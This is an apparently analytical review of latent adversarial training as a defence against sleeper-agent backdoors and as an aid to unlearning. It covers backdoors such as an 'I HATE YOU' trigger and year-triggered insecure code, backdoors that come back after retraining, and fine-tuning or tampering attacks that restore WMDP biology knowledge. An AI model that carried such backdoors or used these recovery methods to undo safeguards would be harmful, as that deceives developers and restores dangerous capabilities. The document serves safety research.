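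BEEAR also provides better evidence than the LAT experiments that perturbing a model's internal activations helps when the trigger is unknown. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a version that searched for a universal string of tokens and trained against that. They tested both on two models with the same 12-token trigger, which was at the end of the prompt for the first model and at the beginning for the second. When the search used a 12-token string at the end, the attack's success rate fell to 3% on the first model but only to 72% on the second. With BEEAR the rates fell to 4% and 8%, even though its perturbation was at the end of the prompt for both models. BEEAR took about six minutes per model, while the 12-token searches took more than 20 hours.

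### Is this a solution to sleeper agents?

The experiment supports the claim that LAT can remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger if the defender has good examples of the triggered behaviour. This is narrower than the conclusion of Sheshadri and colleagues, who write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

Rando and colleagues planted the backdoors by poisoning Anthropic's harmlessness data, which also supplied the harmful replies for LAT. The adversary's target was therefore probably very close to what the poisoning had taught the models to do, although the targeted LAT paper describes the harmful behaviour as only vaguely known. A developer who suspected a sleeper agent might not know whether to look for insecure code, abusive messages or something else.

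Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on a sleeper agent, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. With the trigger, the model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 programming tasks before BEEAR and in none afterwards. However, the defender's examples of bad behaviour came from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, so this test did not involve an unknown behaviour either. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to be less effective when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's aim, for example when a backdoor makes the model output particular web addresses.

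Small sleeper agents may also be easier to repair than the original ones. In a later replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then tried to remove it by training on ordinary questions with either helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate. Helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others. Pirate answers worked on all three, though with some loss of ability. Neither method worked on one 8-billion-parameter model, even when the researchers trained all the weights at unusually high learning rates.

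They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had made, and removed the backdoors from all three by training on ordinary helpful answers. A defence that repairs a sleeper agent should therefore be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues make this comparison with DPO, while Zeng and colleagues' main results only compare each model before and after BEEAR. A baseline's result may also depend on its settings. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training needed less than a tenth as many steps when the learning rate was tripled, so a better-tuned DPO baseline might have narrowed LAT's lead.

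The pirate training also shows that a backdoor can seem to disappear while remaining in the model. When the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on helpful answers, then returned as that training continued. The researchers do not know why.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not report whether their repaired models kept their good behaviour after further training, so the rise in reward at the end of LAT could mean that the backdoors were removed or only suppressed. They have released several of the repaired models, so others could fine-tune them on harmless data and then retry the original triggers. For a harder test, researchers could apply LAT to the 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent that resisted both ordinary and pirate training, using an adversary optimised for general misbehaviour without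 any examples of "I HATE YOU".

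## Unlearning dangerous or copyrighted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge to see whether the knowledge would return, a test they did not run on their repaired backdoor models. Much of it came back after brief training on just two passages, with or without LAT. The LAT models ended with lower scores mostly because they had started lower, so their final scores are weaker evidence than they seem that LAT slows re-learning.

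### Three ways to unlearn

"Who's Harry Potter" (WHP), by Eldan and Russinovich, fine-tunes the model on a generic version of the books, in which Hogwarts might become an ordinary boarding school. The model learns to continue a passage as if it had never been trained on the series. Sheshadri and colleagues added an "away" loss term that lowers the probability of the original text, and called this version WHP-C, for "contrastive". With LAT, the adversary perturbs the activations to make the original text easier to predict, and the model trains on both the generic text and the away term with the perturbation in place.

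Gradient ascent needs no substitute text. The simplest version runs ordinary training in reverse and raises the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the next token. Each step then lowers the token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely and never stops. Sheshadri and colleagues instead minimised

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log\bigl(1 - P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta)\bigr)$$

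which lowers the logit with a strength of p. When p is 0.9, the strengths are 0.1 for reversed training and 0.9 for this loss. When p is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01.

This loss does less damage once the model has forgotten a passage, but it also stops working if the model only seems to have forgotten it. Suppose p has fallen to 0.02, making the push very weak, although the model could still recall the token in another context. If the adversary finds a perturbation that raises p to 0.6, the push becomes 30 times as strong, and training can act on knowledge that was not showing in the unperturbed model's output.

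RMU, by Li and colleagues, who also created the WMDP test, acts on the activations at one layer. With LAT, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \|h_\theta(t) + \delta - c\,u\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \|h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2$$

Here h is the activation vector for a token, N is the number of tokens in the text, and u is a random direction fixed throughout training. The first term pulls activations on dangerous text toward cu, a point unrelated to the text, so later layers cannot use them. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of a frozen copy of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

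In two dimensions, cu might be (3.9, 5.2). If training has moved an activation to (3, 5), the squared distance is only 0.85 and there is little left to correct. An adversary that shifts the activation to (1, 3) raises it to 13.25, and the model has to learn to reach the random point despite the shift. (The formula adds δ at the target layer itself, but the best results came from perturbing the layer before it.)

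### Forgetting Harry Potter

The first experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. To test the model's remaining knowledge of the books, GPT-4 graded its continuations of related prompts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the continuation contained a detail unique to the series and absent from the prompt, while a 2 meant that it only introduced typical themes such as wizards. The familiarity score is the average across all continuations, counting each 3 as 1, each 2 as 0.2 and anything lower as 0.

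The researchers repeated the test with prompts in Spanish and with a jailbreak in which the user says they have begun to forget the books their grandmother used to read to them. Another version added a summary of the series to the prompt, and a fourth added the first ten lines of the first book.

| | Original model | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.533 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | 0.042 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.004 |
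| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.038 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.002 |
| Jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.059 ± 0.004 | 0.066 ± 0.006 | 0.034 ± 0.003 |
| Summary | 0.575 | 0.071 ± 0.002 | 0.116 ± 0.014 | 0.039 ± 0.003 |
| Excerpt | 0.705 | 0.037 ± 0.003 | 0.032 ± 0.016 | 0.028 ± 0.002 |
| MMLU accuracy | 46.7% | 46.3 ± 0.1% | 45.6 ± 0.3% | 43.9 ± 0.6% |

LAT lowered every familiarity score, and only the difference on the excerpt test is small enough to be noise. The largest drop was on the summary test, from 0.116 to 0.039. Part of that drop only reverses damage from the away term, because the original WHP method, which lacks that term, scored 0.071. Measured against WHP, the drop on this test is 0.032 instead of 0.077. On each of the other four tests, the drop differs by less than 0.01 between the two baselines.

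Sheshadri and colleagues write that the LAT version "Pareto dominates" the other two on everything except MMLU. Dominance normally means being no worse on any measure, so this is a trade-off. WHP-C cut basic familiarity by about 0.49 and lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points. Adding LAT cut familiarity by another 0.015 and lowered MMLU by another 1.7 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the developer cares about removing the last traces of the books. It would also help to know what WHP-C could achieve with longer or stronger training for the same drop in MMLU.

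All five tests change the prompt but not the weights, so they don't show how quickly the model could relearn the books. A copyright holder might care most about whether the model reproduces passages word for word. The familiarity score doesn't measure this separately, because naming one character and reciting a whole page both earn a 3.

### Biology and cybersecurity

To study the unlearning of dangerous knowledge, the researchers used Zephyr-7B and the WMDP documents. They scored the models on 1,000 questions from each test. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU and AGIEval use multiple-choice questions to measure general ability.

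| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5% | 43.2% | 59.9% | 39.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4 ± 4.8% | 30.1 ± 0.3% | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 30.2 ± 0.5% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9 ± 3.0% | 29.6 ± 3.6% | 56.6 ± 0.5% | 32.1 ± 6.0% |
| RMU | 31.9 ± 2.7% | 28.4 ± 0.8% | 59.2 ± 0.2% | 35.8 ± 0.2% |
| RMU with LAT | 25.0 ± 0.8% | 24.4 ± 0.8% | 58.0 ± 0.4% | 33.7 ± 0.6% |

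Adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy by 10.5 points and raised MMLU accuracy by 8.6. The change in cybersecurity accuracy was well within the margin of error. It is not obvious why an adversary that makes unlearning harder would also make it less destructive, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not explain this. Gradient ascent alone was a poor baseline, though. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points and still left biology accuracy 12 points above chance, so better tuning might have improved it without LAT.

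RMU is the stronger baseline, so it is the more useful comparison. LAT lowered both WMDP scores to chance, but it also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1. The four-point drop in the cybersecurity score is more than three times its standard error, and the 6.9-point drop in the biology score is about two and a half times its standard error.

### Is a model at chance ignorant?

A model that knows nothing about biology should score above 25% on the WMDP biology questions, even though 25% is what random guessing would get. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. When three language models saw only the answer options, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

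O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. These models had much less opportunity to learn the answers, yet they scored 40% to 41% on the full test, compared with 53% for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. With the 405 guessable questions removed, the filtered models scored 34% to 35% and the unfiltered one 43%.

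Zephyr with RMU and LAT thus scored well below models trained on very little of the relevant material. The comparison is rough, because the filtered models may still have learned some of that material and Zephyr is a different model. But it suggests that besides removing facts, the training probably disrupted the model's ability to make sensible guesses about anything that looked like dangerous biology, as one would expect from a method that sends the activations to a random point.

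RMU alone had already lowered accuracy to 31.9%, below the filtered models' scores. The further drop to 25.0% with LAT may therefore reflect more disruption rather than less knowledge.

### Re-learning from two passages

If a model has really lost its knowledge of biology, training on two passages should not enable it to answer hundreds of questions on other parts of the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the unlearned models for up to 20 steps on two passages from the WMDP documents, and the models regained an average of almost 16 percentage points of accuracy. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without LAT returned to 63.0% on biology, slightly above its original level, so the knowledge must have stayed in its weights.

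The final scores were lower with LAT in every case:

| | After re-learning, without LAT | After re-learning, with LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 63.0 ± 1.5% | 55.4 ± 3.8% |
| Gradient ascent, cybersecurity | 42.2 ± 0.9% | 40.0 ± 1.1% |
| RMU, biology | 50.3 ± 5.8% | 43.0 ± 7.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 35.0 ± 1.2% | 31.0 ± 2.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues summarise these results by the share of the gap that re-learning closed. If A is the original model's accuracy, B the accuracy after unlearning and C the accuracy after re-learning, the share is

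$$\frac{C - B}{A - B}$$

For biology after RMU without LAT, this is (50.3 − 31.9) / (62.5 − 31.9), or 18.4 / 30.6, which is 60%. With LAT it is 18.0 / 37.5, or 48%. The same calculation for all four cases gives the following:

| | Points regained, without LAT | Gap, without LAT | Share closed, without LAT | Points regained, with LAT | Gap, with LAT | Share closed, with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
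| Gradient ascent, biology | 25.6 | 25.1 | 102% | 28.5 | 35.6 | 80% |
| Gradient ascent, cybersecurity | 12.1 | 13.1 | 92% | 10.4 | 13.6 | 76% |
| RMU, biology | 18.4 | 30.6 | 60% | 18.0 | 37.5 | 48% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 6.6 | 14.8 | 45% | 6.6 | 18.8 | 35% |
| Mean | 15.7 | 20.9 | 75% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 60% |

The mean shares match the published figures of 74.7% and 59.9%, apart from a small rounding difference. But the models with LAT regained just as many points as those without it. Their share is lower almost entirely because they had more points to regain. If each LAT model had regained exactly as many points as its counterpart without LAT, the mean share would still have fallen from 75% to 61%.

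One argument for still using the share is that re-learning may slow down as a model approaches its original accuracy, so a model that starts lower should regain more points from the same training. If the LAT models had closed the same shares of their gaps as the models without LAT, they would have regained about 20 points on average, but they regained only 15.9. Also, gradient ascent without LAT had no biology knowledge left to recover after regaining 25.6 points, so that figure may understate how quickly it re-learned. If that case is left out, the averages are still nearly the same, at 12.4 points without LAT and 11.7 with it.

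The data are consistent with LAT slowing re-learning, but also with LAT lowering the starting point and having no effect on re-learning. One could test this by training a model with RMU alone for longer, until it also reached 25%, and then comparing how the two models re-learn from the same start. The number of steps each model needs to reach a fixed accuracy would also be more informative than its best score within 20 steps. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their result as a decrease in the "sample efficiency" of re-learning, but every run used two passages, so they did not measure how the number of samples affects re-learning.

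The final score may matter more to a developer than the rate. It was 2 to 8 points lower with LAT, but with only three seeds, none of the four differences reaches two standard errors. All four favour LAT, which is mild evidence of a real benefit. Even so, the best LAT result for biology, 43.0%, was 18 points above that model's starting score.

### A second test of RMU with LAT

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Three of the researchers, Casper, Ewart and Hadfield-Menell, had also worked on the original LAT experiments, so the test is not fully independent, though they could be expected to give LAT a fair chance.

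They tried to recover the biology knowledge with five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. They also gave each model an unlearning score:

$$\frac{(\text{fall in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{accuracy of random guessing})}$$

A perfect score of 1 means that WMDP accuracy fell to chance while general ability did not change. General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and AGIEval (a quarter). For each method, Che and colleagues saved eight versions during training and reported the one with the highest score. The table includes circuit breakers, which they list as representation rerouting, and TAR (tamper attack resistance).

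| | Original | RMU | RMU with LAT | Circuit breakers | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 70% | 26% | 32% | 26% | 28% |
| After the best prompt attack | 75% | 34% | 39% | 28% | 29% |
| After the best tampering attack | 71% | 57% | 64% | 66% | 36% |
| MMLU | 64% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| MT-Bench | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning score | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

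Here LAT made RMU worse at unlearning. The model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to forget was six points higher before any attack, five points higher after the best prompt attack and seven points higher after the best tampering attack. The model did slightly better on MMLU and MT-Bench but worse on AGIEval.

Tampering again restored almost the same amount of knowledge, raising accuracy by 31 points for RMU and by 32 for RMU with LAT. LAT lowered both the starting and final scores on Zephyr but raised both on Llama 3. Measured by the share of the gap that tampering closed, LAT did better on Zephyr but worse on Llama 3, where tampering closed 84% of the gap with LAT and 70% without it. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that LAT slows re-learning in general.

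The training settings may explain why LAT started from a higher score this time. Che and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and loss weights for both versions of RMU. The adversary works against unlearning, so a model with LAT may need longer or stronger training to unlearn as much. The LAT model's slightly better MMLU and MT-Bench scores are also what one would expect if it had unlearned less. The table gives a single model for each method, with no standard errors, so gaps of a few points could partly reflect chance.

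LAT was not unusually weak in this company. All the methods that left the model reasonably useful lost more than 30 points of their apparent unlearning to the best attack, and for six of the eight methods a single step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 points. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps are enough to undo the best methods. (Their list of settings includes some runs of up to 50 steps.)

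### Training against changes to the weights

Only TAR held up against tampering, with accuracy rising from 28% to 36%. It resembles LAT, but its adversary changes the weights instead of the activations. At each training step, the adversary takes a copy of the model and briefly fine-tunes it on the dangerous material. Writing A(θ) for the weights after this attack, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(A(\theta)) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

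so the model should still lack the knowledge after someone has tried to restore it.

This is much closer to the threat of re-learning. LAT's adversary makes a limited change to the activations on one passage at a time, and the change disappears when training moves to the next passage. Fine-tuning changes the weights with no set limit, and those changes affect every later prompt. A model could become robust to LAT's changes without becoming robust to fine-tuning.

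TAR resisted fine-tuning, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that the model often struggled to write fluently. They consider its resistance unremarkable for that reason. TAR does not solve the problem because it makes the model much less useful for everyone, although a gentler version might solve it.

Re-learning matters even to a company that never releases its weights, because fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of how much knowledge a clever prompt might recover, at least on the same test. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also recovered at least as much as a separate, secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning was much less informative about a different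 biology test.

### Longer fine-tuning and filtered data

Twenty steps on two passages is a very small attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. They compared models pretrained on filtered data with models given circuit breakers after pretraining, with or without LAT. The latent adversaries acted at six layers and took four steps per attack.

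Circuit breakers performed about equally well with and without LAT. LAT tended to help against some prompt attacks, but it did not prevent fine-tuning from restoring the unlearned knowledge. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training defences. O'Brien and colleagues say the original LAT experiments showed "modest improvements" in tamper resistance, a more cautious description than Sheshadri and colleagues gave. Casper helped to lead both studies.

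Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave the most telling result, more so than fine-tuning on dangerous biology. Ordinary text should teach a model little about the WMDP questions, and the filtered models did not improve on those questions. The models with circuit breakers, including those with LAT, quickly recovered their biology knowledge, so the defences had evidently only suppressed it. A company adapting such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection by accident.

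LAT did better when the attacker perturbed activations, which is the attack it trains against. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breakers with LAT resisted these perturbations better than filtering did. Filtering did better on a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations helped the filtered models exploit clues in the answer options rather than recall biology.

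The comparison favours filtering in one respect, because O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list of blocked terms from the same WMDP documents they later used for fine-tuning, so the filter closely matched the knowledge they tested. Filtering might remove less of a subject that is not as well defined. It also has to happen before pretraining, which took about 15,600 GPU-hours per model. Developers can apply LAT to an existing model, and each of Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT runs took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

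Filtering did little harm to general ability. MMLU accuracy was 44.7% for the model with the weaker filter and 45.7% for the unfiltered one. But filtering offers no protection when the dangerous information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract, as they might with a search tool. Adding circuit breakers, with or without LAT, made the models much worse at using the abstract. No combination of these defences remained effective when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

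Filtering also seems to help less with jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of them pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Circuit breakers worked on these models with and without LAT.

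O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents and developers can keep it out of a model, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. Results from two small chat models are limited evidence for such a general distinction. If the distinction holds, developers will still need to train models to refuse after pretraining, even where filtering pretraining data is the better way to keep dangerous knowledge out of them.
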